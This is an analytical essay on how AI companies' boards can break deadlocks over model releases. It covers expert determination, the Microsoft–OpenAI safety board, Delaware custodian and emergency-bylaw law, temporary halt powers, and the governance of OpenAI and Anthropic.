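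An expert can settle a dispute about a release only if the directors disagree about the facts. Suppose again that holding back a safe model costs $10 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $1 billion, so the company should hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. Three directors put the chance at 0.5% and three put it at 3%. If an expert finds that it is 2%, all six should agree to hold the model back.

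Suppose all six directors agree that a model has a 0.8% chance of being dangerous. The three cautious directors think a disaster would cost $2 billion, because they count losses to the public that the others leave out. They would hold back any model with more than a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, so they want to stop this one, while the other three want to release it. An expert cannot settle the dispute by testing the model, because the directors disagree about whose losses matter.

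The question put to the expert also has to be narrow. Asking her whether a model is safe hands her the board's decision. A more suitable question is whether the model, with its safeguards on, can carry out any of twenty specified attacks, which she can test and report on by a deadline. The company should appoint her before any dispute begins, since directors who need to agree on an expert may leave the post empty, like the independent seat at QLess. It should also decide whether the model stays unreleased while she works.

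The safest place for such a clause is the charter, which can give board powers to someone else. If the clause appears only in a contract, an opponent may argue that the directors have given away a duty they must perform themselves. Arbitration is harder to put in the charter because, under Section 115 of the Delaware Code, a charter cannot keep claims about directors' duties out of the state's courts. A company that wants to arbitrate such claims needs the stockholders concerned to sign a separate agreement.

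### The safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release, which Microsoft described in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, including through adversarial tests, and the board examined that documentation. It reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then separately reviewed its own products.

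Neither company seems to have published who sat on the board, how its members voted or what happened if they disagreed. If each company chose half the members, a vote could tie. The board was independent of OpenAI's directors, but both companies behind it stood to make money from a release.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. OpenAI had advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the joint board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

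Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test in India, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from Keach Hagey's book about the company. He also told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The test became one of the "red flags" that led the directors to dismiss him, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

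Microsoft could run the test because it already had the model. The joint board could stop the test only if Microsoft's managers chose to obey or if OpenAI was willing to enforce the companies' agreement against its largest investor. OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if it had withheld the finished model, or whatever Microsoft needed to run it, until the joint board approved. The directors also needed to hear the joint board's decisions directly from the joint board, but they relied on the chief executive, whose company wanted the releases.

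Someone can also avoid a review by claiming that a model does not need one. According to AI Directory, Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had decided that a new model could skip the joint board, and that his statement was false. A company can guard against such a misunderstanding or lie by requiring its lawyers to send any exemption to the reviewers in writing.

OpenAI had even less influence when it could only advise. It warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway in February 2023, and it gave some users biased or incorrect answers.

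### The panel that would have verified AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI later agreed to let outside experts settle a different question, whether OpenAI had achieved *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI. OpenAI's charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, for years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. He also cites a report by The Information that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, or about $100 billion. That definition could be easier to check than the charter's, but a very profitable system might meet it without being generally intelligent.

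In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the claim. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would spread the payments over a longer period. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. It would also remain the only cloud provider offering OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI. Its rights to the models and products would last until 2032 whatever the panel found.

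The panel resembled an expert determination, since outsiders would answer one question with fixed consequences. OpenAI would gain financially from an early finding of AGI and Microsoft from a late one, so neither could credibly judge the matter alone. But the companies do not seem to have announced who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or how long they would have. The experts might have had to apply a vague definition with billions of dollars at stake. Under the announced terms, Microsoft also had no way to start the process if OpenAI never declared AGI.

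The panel's verdict on whether a system was AGI would not have settled whether a safety committee should release it. A model that falls far short of AGI can still help someone attack a power grid, and a company could keep a system that qualifies as AGI safely inside its laboratory.

The clause almost certainly no longer stands. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for determining it. But on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft would keep its licence to the models and products through 2032, but the licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison concluded that the clause was dead "as far as I can tell". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite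 their deal* also reported that the clause was gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reported that no independent panel remained.

The arrangement lasted six months, and there is no sign that anyone asked the panel for a verdict. The immediate reason for the new deal was apparently that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, and Microsoft feared this would break their contract. According to The Decoder, Altman and Nadella negotiated the changes themselves. They replaced a question that experts would have struggled to answer with a date and a sum of money, which are easy to check. It is often best to remove a disputed definition from a contract before anyone has to apply it.

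### Buying out the other side

Companies that own a business together often plan for deadlock with a buy-out clause. In one common version, either owner may name a price for half of the business. The other must then either sell its own half or buy the first owner's half at that price. Since the first owner doesn't know which the other will choose, it has a reason to name a fair price.

This works well when the owners cannot stand each other, but badly when they disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose one owner thinks the model is safe and values the whole company at $10 billion. The other thinks it is dangerous and, because she expects lawsuits, values the company at $6 billion. If he names a price of $4 billion for a half share, she sells, because she thinks her half is worth only $3 billion. If she names that price, he buys, because he thinks her half is worth $5 billion. Either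 way, he ends up with the company and can release the model even if it is dangerous.

The richer owner has a further advantage. If the other owner cannot raise $2 billion to buy him out, he can name that price and she will have to sell a stake she values at $3 billion.

Such a clause would also work badly for OpenAI and Anthropic. If the OpenAI Foundation sold its stake and its right to choose directors, it would have money but could no longer oversee the business. Anthropic's trust holds a share that gives it votes but no economic rights, so the share's price under an ordinary valuation would be near zero.

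### Outsiders who can only inform

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Altman had pledged to do the same at OpenAI. On 29 September both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but courts cannot enforce it.

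Neither the evaluators nor the auditor appears to have the power to stop a release, but they may still influence the decision. If a board is split three to three, a report that changes one director's mind creates a majority. An evaluator who reports only to the chief executive cannot have that effect, so it matters a great deal whether evaluators may go to the directors without the chief executive's permission.

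A company can give an outside evaluator's findings more force by deciding their consequences in advance. It might require four of six directors to approve a release if the evaluator has no serious objection, and five if she does. If only four directors were in favour, her objection would stop the release even though she has no vote. The company would then have to treat her more like a decision-maker, with rules about her conflicts of interest and about what happens if she finishes late.

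Evaluators also depend on the company for access. Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the two companies dropped a plan to test each other's models after it had reached the contract stage. He sees this as a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, which seems too strong, since the companies had published tests of each other's models in August 2025. But they could abandon the second plan without any obvious penalty, and an evaluator whose access depends on the company's goodwill may soften her criticism to keep it. A fixed contract that the company cannot end early would help.

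### When a court appoints a custodian

Delaware's section 226, on custodians, is easier for deadlocked stockholders to use than for deadlocked directors. Stockholders need only have failed to elect successors to directors whose terms had ended (Justia, *§ 226. Appointment of custodian or receiver of corporation on deadlock*, 2021). When the Court of Chancery refused a custodian to stockholders in that position, the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. Herrmann (1982), in *Giuricich v. Emtrol Corp*, explained that they did not have to prove irreparable injury to the business. Without this rule, the old directors could stay in office for as long as the stockholders remained divided, which would suit whichever side had chosen most of them.

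In another case, the stockholders of a family company deadlocked in 1998, and its nine directors stayed on. The tie was still unresolved when five outside directors left during 1999, which left a board of four siblings and no one who might have been neutral. Two of the siblings then refused to attend that year's stockholder meeting, and the other two asked for a custodian, according to FindLaw's *Del. Ct. May Appoint Custodian When Shareholder Deadlock Bars Election*.

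Divided directors face a harder test, which also requires actual or threatened injury to the business, according to Morris James' *Chancery Denies Motion Seeking Appointment of a Receiver*. Even when an applicant meets it, the court may refuse the request. In the December 2022 case that the law firm describes, the court found that the applicant had not met the test. Applicants must also generally show that the deadlock has lasted for a significant time and that nothing less drastic would end it, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Custodians* (2022).

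This test favors directors who want to release a model over those who want to stop it, because the injury that counts is injury to the business. A company that cannot launch its main product is plainly losing money, and a stockholder could say so in court. But if the cautious directors fear that the model will help somebody make a weapon, most of the injury would fall on people outside the company. Those directors would have to argue that the disaster would ruin the company too.

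Directors cannot apply for a custodian as directors, because section 226 gives that right to stockholders. At a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors, it may be unclear who can apply. If someone applies for a custodian at a charity, Delaware's attorney general must receive a copy of the application within a week, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*. Unless the court orders otherwise, a custodian must keep the business going rather than close it and distribute its assets.

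### The founders of TransPerfect

The best-known modern custodian case, *Shawe v. Elting*, concerned TransPerfect, a profitable translation company. Its founders, Philip Shawe and Elizabeth Elting, were its only directors. Elting owned half of the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the rest. The founders fought over pay, hiring and almost everything else, and in May 2014 Elting asked the court for a custodian.

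In December 2014 the court refused to appoint an interim custodian, although both the board and the stockholders were deadlocked, according to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog (2014). In August 2015, after a trial, Chancellor Andre Bouchard ordered a custodian to sell the company. Lawyers noticed the decision because the company was solvent and doing well, according to Delaware Business Court Insider's *Chancery Orders Sale of Solvent Company to Resolve Board Deadlock* (2015). Shawe appealed and lost in the Delaware Supreme Court in February 2017, by four votes to one. The custodian sold Elting's half to Shawe, and the sale closed in May 2018.

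Bouchard had considered appointing a custodian only to break ties on the board, but he decided against it because it would have involved an outsider and the court in running the company for a long time. Judges would be even less willing to supervise an AI company's ongoing decisions about model releases than ongoing decisions about hiring translators.

A forced sale has the same weakness as a buy-out clause. A custodian looks for a good price, and the highest bidder for an AI company may well be the one most eager to release its models.

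### Ending a deadlock with new shares

In *Coster v. UIP*, a board ended a stockholder deadlock before a court could. UIP managed property in Washington, D.C. After one of its owners died, his widow, Marion Coster, held half the shares and Steven Schwat held the other half. They failed to elect directors at two meetings in 2018, so Schwat and his allies stayed on the board. Coster then asked a court to appoint a custodian.

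That August, the board sold new shares to Peter Bonnell, a director and long-serving executive. The sale gave him a third of the company and cut Coster's stake from a half to a third. This ended the tie, so there was no longer a reason to appoint a custodian. Coster sued to cancel the sale. The Court of Chancery ruled against her in 2020, the Supreme Court sent the case back in 2021, and the lower court ruled against her again in 2022. The Supreme Court upheld that ruling in June 2023.

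The Supreme Court held that directors who interfere with a stockholder vote must show that they faced a real threat to an important interest of the company and did not act for selfish reasons. Their response must also be reasonable and must not coerce the stockholders or deprive them of an effective vote. UIP's directors met this test because appointing a custodian with wide powers might have allowed important clients to end their contracts. They had also promised Bonnell a stake before the dispute.

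A tied board cannot use this method, because the directors need a majority to issue shares. But it is a risk for anyone who relies on a balance between stockholders to restrain a company. If two founders each hold half the votes so that neither can act alone, a board that favours one of them may be able to upset the balance with a single sale of shares. The founders can prevent this by requiring that both of them consent to new voting shares, but this creates another veto. A right to elect particular directors is safer, because issuing ordinary shares does not change who holds that right.

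### Provisional directors in California

California offers a milder remedy than a custodian. Section 308 of the state's Corporations Code allows a court to appoint a *provisional director* if a company has an even number of directors who are equally divided and the division endangers its business. This extra director must be impartial, has the usual vote, and serves until the deadlock ends or until the court or the stockholders remove her. Any director, or stockholders with a third of the votes, can ask for one. Section 5225 provides much the same for public-benefit nonprofits.

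A provisional director seems well suited to a board split three to three, because the company keeps its owners and managers and the new director can hear the arguments before voting. But both sections cover companies incorporated in California, so they probably do not help OpenAI or Anthropic, which have their main offices there but are Delaware corporations. California also tries to apply some of its company law to businesses from other states that operate mostly in California. Section 308 is not one of those rules, and Delaware's courts reject the attempt anyway.

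In Delaware, the Court of Chancery may also appoint a provisional director, instead of a custodian, if the company is a *close corporation*, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 352*. A company has to choose that status in its charter and can have no more than 30 stockholders, which rules out almost any AI developer that has raised money from investors and paid its staff in shares. A developer that doesn't qualify could write a similar rule into its charter and name an institution, instead of the court, to choose the extra director.

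### What attorneys general can do

A charity has no owners who can sue its directors, so the law gives that job mainly to state attorneys general. They can demand documents, investigate, sue directors who misuse a charity's assets or neglect its purpose, and ask a court to order changes. California's law on supervising charities also covers charities from other states that do business or hold property in California. The state's attorney general therefore has authority over a Delaware nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation, even though a California court probably could not appoint a provisional director to its board.

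Attorneys general exercise much of this power through negotiation. A charity that wants to restructure needs assurance that the attorney general will not sue, and it may accept conditions to get that assurance. In 2025, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that safety decisions would come before financial considerations (Fortune, 2025).

But an attorney general has no vote on the board. If six directors disagree in good faith about a model and tie, none of them has neglected the charity's purpose, so she would have little to take to court. Nobody can force her to act. She is a politician with many other duties, and her office is unlikely to employ people who can test an advanced AI system in a week.

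An attorney general's powers over charities also don't cover Anthropic, because it is a for-profit company and the trust that elects most of its directors relies on a law about noncharitable purposes. She could still pursue Anthropic under the laws that apply to every business, such as those against deceiving consumers, but those laws don't let her supervise how the company governs itself.

### A release due on Friday

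Courts take far longer to resolve these disputes than a company usually has before a release:

| Dispute | What the court had to settle | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| QLess | Who sat on the board | About six months from the first resignation |
| TransPerfect | Whether to appoint a custodian and sell | 15 months to the first order, 33 months to the end of the appeal, four years to the sale |
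| UIP | Whether the new shares were valid | Almost five years from the sale of the shares |
| Musk and OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose | About two years |

Court cases can be slow. Musk filed his suit in 2024 and the trial began in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case over George Farley's one-man board at Applied Energetics was also slow. A company that released a model every four months would have released eight between Elting's first request and the end of Shawe's appeal.

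These figures are for final decisions. A judge can issue a *temporary restraining order* within days, sometimes hours, to keep things as they are until a proper hearing. The applicant needs a plausible legal claim and has to show that, without the order, she would suffer harm that no later judgment could repair. The judge also weighs that harm against the harm the order would do to the other side.

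A tied vote does not give anyone a legal claim. But suppose the charter forbids releasing a model without the board's approval, the directors tie, and the chief executive schedules a release anyway. A stockholder could ask a judge beforehand to stop it, because the release would break a written rule and nobody could take the model back once outsiders had copied it. If the charter does not mention releases, the stockholder would probably have no rule to enforce, and the release would go ahead.

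The charter also needs to ensure that someone has both the right to sue to enforce it and the will to do so. Stockholders usually have the right, but those who expect to profit from the release may prefer not to use it. The company could give a share, and with it the right to sue, to an organisation that has no financial interest in the release. It could also require management to tell that organisation about every tied vote on the day it happens.

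## Keeping seats filled and acting in an emergency

Courts usually take too long to stop a release that is days away. A company therefore needs enough directors in office to decide for itself, and someone who can halt the release while they decide.

A single vacancy left the trust's directors without a majority on Anthropic's board. The trust fills four of the seven seats, but one of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive, who was not one of the trust's directors, break ties, so he would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had disagreed. There is no sign that they did. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed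 before selling shares to the public, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized members" of the board, meaning a majority of the seats but not necessarily of the directors serving at a given time.

Suppose each of four directors has a 15% chance of leaving in any year. If replacing a director takes five months, at least one seat will be empty about a fifth of the time. If it takes one month, that falls to about a twentieth.

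### Filling seats on time

The simplest way to avoid a vacancy is to keep the old director until the new one arrives. Delaware directors whose terms end stay on by default. A director who resigns leaves at once by default, but section 141 of the Delaware Code lets her delay her resignation until a later date or a particular event, such as her successor being ready to take over. If she chooses a later date, section 223 normally lets her vote on her replacement before she leaves. A company can ask new directors to promise to resign in one of these ways.

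Neither method helps if a director dies or has to leave immediately because of a conflict of interest. Appointers who like the current director can also keep her in office by never choosing a successor. The charter should therefore set a deadline for appointments, such as 30 days after a seat becomes empty or a term ends, and name a second body to make the appointment if the first misses it.

The body that fills a seat when the trust is late should not gain from the delay. If founders could fill a trust's seat after 30 days, they would have a reason to slow down the trust's search, for example by taking weeks over background checks. A university or a retired judge has less to gain. Section 223 also lets the trust's other directors fill the seat by default, so a charter that reserves this right for the trust alone removes a useful fallback.

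A faster method is to keep a list of people who have already agreed to serve. The body that elects a director could sign a written consent in advance, electing the first person on the list if the seat becomes empty. But under section 228 of the Delaware Code, such a consent can take effect no more than 60 days after it is given, so the body would have to sign a new one every 60 days. The company could instead write the succession into its charter, since Delaware's rules on vacancies apply only if the charter and bylaws do not provide otherwise. The people on the list should complete their conflict checks beforehand so that the paperwork doesn't take up their first days in office.

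When fewer than half of a board's seats are occupied, stockholders with at least 10% of the votes for the empty seats can ask the Court of Chancery to order an election, as Fox Rothschild's *DGCL Section 223 Petitioning the Court to Fill Vacant Director Positions* explains. For example, if three directors remained on a board of seven and appointed four colleagues, those stockholders could ask for an election to replace the four.

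### A quorum that survives departures

On a board of seven, the bylaws can usually lower the quorum from four to three. The board could then lose four directors and still act, but if only three attended a meeting, two of them could bind the company. The company could compromise by keeping the quorum at four for ordinary business and lowering it to three for halting a release or filling a seat. The statute does not expressly provide for a quorum that varies with the subject, so the company should get legal advice on the wording.

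A company may also want to require at least one director from each side at every meeting, but then either side can stop a meeting by staying away. The company can avoid this by letting the board meet 24 hours later even if that side stays away again.

One absence or disagreement can more easily stop a small committee from acting. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's safety and risk committee had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. If Delaware's default rules apply, the committee can act only if both attend and agree. A third member would prevent most ties, and a named alternate could replace a member who was ill.

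### Emergency bylaws

Section 110 of the Delaware Code lets a board adopt *emergency bylaws*, which override the charter and the rest of the corporation law while an emergency lasts. The section covers an attack on the United States or on a place where the company does business or usually holds its meetings, a nuclear disaster, "any catastrophe" (such as a pandemic), and any "other similar emergency condition". BCLP's *Emergency Bylaws Considerations in Light of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond* describes the list as having a "distinct Cold War flavor".

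Emergency bylaws can let whoever attends a meeting count as a quorum. The board can also approve in advance a list of people who will count as directors if they are needed to reach a quorum. Anyone who acts under the emergency bylaws is liable only for wilful misconduct.

Before 2020, emergency bylaws applied only if the emergency made it hard to assemble a quorum, as the 2019 text in LegalFix's *Section 110* shows. Skadden's *Adoption of Emergency Bylaws Continues* (2021) reports that an amendment in July 2020 removed this condition. Emergency bylaws can therefore now apply even if every director can join a call. A company's own clause may still be narrower than the statute, and one example in Law Insider's *Emergency Bylaws Clause Samples* contains the old condition. The District of Columbia's law has a similar condition, according to PocketLaw's *Emergency bylaws*.

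An AI system that cut off a city's electricity would probably create an emergency under section 110. The break-in at Hugging Face is less likely to qualify, because it was serious for the companies involved but hardly comparable to a war or a pandemic. A test showing that an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon almost certainly would not qualify, because the statute refers to "the existence" of a catastrophe and none has happened yet. Section 110 is therefore least likely to apply while a halt could still prevent the harm.

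Emergency bylaws would not necessarily break a tie either, because they mainly provide replacements for missing directors. Section 110 could also weaken a safety structure. Suppose a catastrophe leaves only two of seven directors able to attend a meeting. If the company has no emergency bylaws, the two most senior officers present count as directors to make up the quorum of four, so managers would be half of the group overseeing management. A company can prevent this by adopting emergency bylaws in advance, with a list of substitutes named by the body that chose the missing directors.

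### A temporary power to stop

Section 110 does not rule out other emergency powers that are consistent with the rest of the corporation law, so a company can create its own power to order a temporary halt and use it before any disaster happens.

One person should hold the emergency power at a time, with a substitute, so that someone can always answer a call. A director can hold it as a one-member committee of the board. An employee such as the head of safety probably knows the systems better, but the chief executive can usually overrule or dismiss an employee, so the charter would have to forbid both.

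An emergency halt should last long enough for the people reviewing it to meet and study the evidence. Seven days might be enough for a release. The rule also has to specify what happens if the dispute is still unresolved when that time runs out. If the release then goes ahead, directors who want it can get it by delaying the meeting, but if the halt continues until a majority lifts it, directors who oppose the release can block it with a tied vote. Sending the dispute to a tie-breaker gives both sides less reason to stall. Whoever holds the power to order a halt should need new evidence to order another, because otherwise they could keep renewing the first one.

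The safety committee might have to confirm an emergency halt within 48 hours. Neither the person who ordered the halt nor anyone whose bonus depends on the release should vote.

Section 110 limits liability only for people who act under emergency bylaws. For any other halt, the company should promise to pay the legal costs of the person who ordered it, and not to dismiss or demote her for it if she acted in good faith. The promise should last well beyond the halt, since an angry chief executive can wait six months and then dismiss her on a pretext.

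**Access to staff and test results.** Section 220 gives directors a right to examine company records for purposes related to their work. If the company refuses, it has to prove in court that the request is improper. But a lawsuit takes time, and the right doesn't cover conversations with the engineers who ran the tests. Nor does it extend to an employee or outsider who holds the power to stop. The company's rules should let whoever holds that power question staff without a manager present, read the raw results and have a test repeated. Outside evaluators should send their warnings to that person and all the directors at the same time as they send them to the chief executive. This will soon matter at Anthropic, which still plans to have such evaluators work inside the company, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

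Most halts may turn out to be false alarms. Suppose 2% of new models are dangerous, and an evaluator raises an alarm about 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, she will raise an alarm about 16 dangerous ones and 98 safe ones, so about six out of seven alarms will be false. With the costs assumed in the earlier examples, releasing a model after an alarm has an expected cost of about $140 million, compared with less than $9 million for holding it back. Halting is therefore worthwhile even though it is usually unnecessary, but staff may stop taking alarms seriously after several false ones.

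### An invented example: 72 hours before a release

In this invented example, a company's board has seven seats. Four belong to a mission body, a group without a financial stake that protects the company's public purpose, and three belong to the founders. One of the mission body's seats has been empty for ten days. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 72 hours before the release of a new model, an outside evaluator reports that the model can attack the software that controls power grids. The three mission directors want to stop the release, and the founders' three directors want it to go ahead.

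The first charter has no rules on ties, vacancies or releases, so the chief executive decides when to release a model. Under the second charter, such a report halts the release for up to 14 days. A named successor fills any empty seat, and if the board ties on whether to lift the halt, an outside tie-breaker decides.

| Hours after the report | Charter silent on ties | Charter with a halt as the default |
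|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chief executive gets the report and asks his staff to check it | All six directors get the report, and the company halts the release |
| 10 | An engineer tells a mission director, who asks for a board meeting | The company calls the named successor, who now works for a competitor and declines |
| 24 | The directors are still waiting for their meeting | The board ties over lifting the halt, and the tie-breaker takes over |
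| 36 | The board ties over a motion to halt, so the motion fails | The tie-breaker hears from both sides |
| 72 | The chief executive releases the model | The halt remains in force unless the tie-breaker has lifted it |

Under the first charter, the mission directors could still have won by filling the empty seat. Section 223 would have let them do so without the founders' consent, and a fourth mission director could have given them a four-to-three majority. But after the tie they had only 36 hours to find someone, and candidates may refuse, as they did at Applied Energetics. Even if they had found one, the founders might have challenged the appointment in court, and the new director would have known less about the model than anyone else on the board. If the alarm was false, the mission directors could have stopped a safe model with the vote of someone they had recruited for that purpose.

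The second charter gives the company more time, although its list of successors was out of date. Suppose the company's engineers find on Thursday that the evaluator tested the model without the safeguards customers will get. If this convinces one mission director, the board can lift the halt by four votes to two and release the model on schedule. If it convinces none of them, perhaps because they think users might get around the safeguards, the tie-breaker still has to decide.

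She may be unable to assess the evidence. Suppose she is a retired judge, and the founders' engineers tell her the test was unrealistic while the evaluator insists it was realistic. If she decides no better than a coin toss would, she will lift the halt on half of the dangerous models that reach her. An adviser whom neither side pays would help, as would a rule that she must keep the halt until someone has repeated the test. But if she keeps every halt because she is never sure, the outcome will be the same as under the default.

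The halt's expiry date creates another weakness. If the tie-breaker has not decided by the fourteenth day, the halt ends and the chief executive can release the model. Staff could take ten days to give the tie-breaker the test records, which would leave her four days to study them. The charter can prevent this by pausing the fourteen-day count until she has everything she asked for.

A halt also does not bring back copies of a model that are already outside the company. If a cloud provider has a copy, as Microsoft had of GPT-4 in 2022, the company needs a contractual right to make the provider stop too.

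### Rehearsing the procedure and publishing it

A drill can reveal many of these faults before a real emergency. At least once a year, the company could send its directors a clearly marked practice report at an unexpected hour and time each step until the engineers confirm that they could have stopped the release. One director should pretend to be unreachable, and someone should call every person on the list of successors. Staff should also practise lifting a halt, since people will hesitate to order one if nobody knows how to end it.

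The tie-breaker can practise on old cases without being told how they turned out. If she judges ten cases, half of which were false alarms, she has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right by guessing. A good score is therefore some evidence that she can judge a live case.

Outsiders need to see the rules to check them. Under section 220, stockholders with a proper purpose can inspect the bylaws, board minutes and papers given to directors. But they must give the company five business days to reply before going to court, and the company can insist on confidentiality. The public has no right to inspect these documents. A writer using the name "loops" had to work out by elimination that Anthropic's trust had appointed Liddell, because the announcement left out who had chosen him. The writer also urged Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement.

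A company should publish every document that gives someone the power to appoint a director or stop a release, leaving out details that would help an attacker. It should also publish who filled each seat, when any seat became empty and the deadline for filling it. The successors' names can stay private to protect them from lobbying, but the company can state how many there are and when they last confirmed they would serve. After each halt, it should report how long the halt lasted, who confirmed it and why it ended.

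The same reports should include the results of drills. If the fastest drill took 80 hours, the procedure could not have stopped a release 72 hours away.

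## OpenAI since 2025: a nonprofit board over a company board

Nine people sit on both of OpenAI's boards. They make up the whole board of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business, and all but two members of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the corporation. The two boards are therefore unlikely to block each other, but the Foundation is also unlikely to overrule the company.

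The structure dates from 28 October 2025. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but changed the plan at the prompting of the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Both attorneys general then agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments. California's are listed in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are much the same.

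### Who chooses the company's directors

The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it keeps them, only its board can appoint the Group's directors. The memorandum does not specify what majority the Foundation's board needs. Under Delaware's default rules, six of its eleven directors would have to attend, and a majority of those present would decide. A nonprofit's charter can change this.

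The Foundation can also replace the Group's directors at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Group's shareholders can remove them too, by a two-thirds vote, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that sees the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, or three directors on a board of nine.

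When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group and Microsoft owned about 27%. If votes follow stakes and the Foundation opposes a removal, the removal needs the support of about 90% of all the other shares, so Microsoft could block it by opposing it as well. The Foundation's stake has since shrunk, perhaps to 22%, which would lower the required support to about 86%.

The shareholders cannot choose the replacements, but a removal could still change the majority until the Foundation fills the empty seats. If the board is split five to four and the shareholders remove three of the five, the four would outnumber the remaining two. The Foundation can fill the seats the same day if it has candidates ready, and the shareholders must wait a year before removing anyone else.

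The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or weaken the Class N shares. It needs approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for certain shares, mainly those it issues in acquisitions. This makes it harder to dilute the Foundation's control by issuing shares, the way UIP's board diluted Marion Coster's.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days don't begin until the notice is complete. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. He must also get advance notice of any material change to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). But the memorandum does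 not require notice of a release, a halt or a tied vote. He may learn of these only in meetings with the Group's senior managers, who must be available every quarter, or with members of a Foundation committee, who must be available twice a year.

### Leaving out the shareholders' money

Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the stockholders' interests against those of other people. But on safety and security, OpenAI Group's charter allows its board and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

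The rule can change whether a model should be released. In the earlier examples, releasing a dangerous model cost $1 billion and holding back a safe one cost $10 million, so it made sense to hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If $9 million of that $10 million is profit that shareholders lose, OpenAI's directors must ignore it, and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The rule would also help settle a dispute between directors who count the public's losses and directors who count only the company's, because the second group would be breaking the rule.

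Directors can still disagree about how dangerous a model is or what the mission requires. A director who wants a release can argue that the model will speed up medical research, or that the revenue will pay for safety work, even if his real concern is the share price.

The Foundation has its own financial motive. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, and it will receive many more shares if the Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says this links the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term value. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed, which might bias the SSC's release decisions.

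### Approving a release or halting one

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to make recommendations. *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The 2025 agreements keep the committee at the OpenAI Foundation and bar its chair from the OpenAI Group board. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

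Under the memorandum, the Group and the Foundation were also to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. A two-two committee vote would block a release under an approval right but not under a power to halt.

The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), which relayed a TechCrunch report. That sounds more like a right of approval. OpenAI has not published the contract that would settle the question, but the attorney general of California should have a copy because the memorandum requires OpenAI to send him one.

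OpenAI has also kept private the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority, and does not seem to have published the committee's quorum or voting rule. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee vote could end in a tie.

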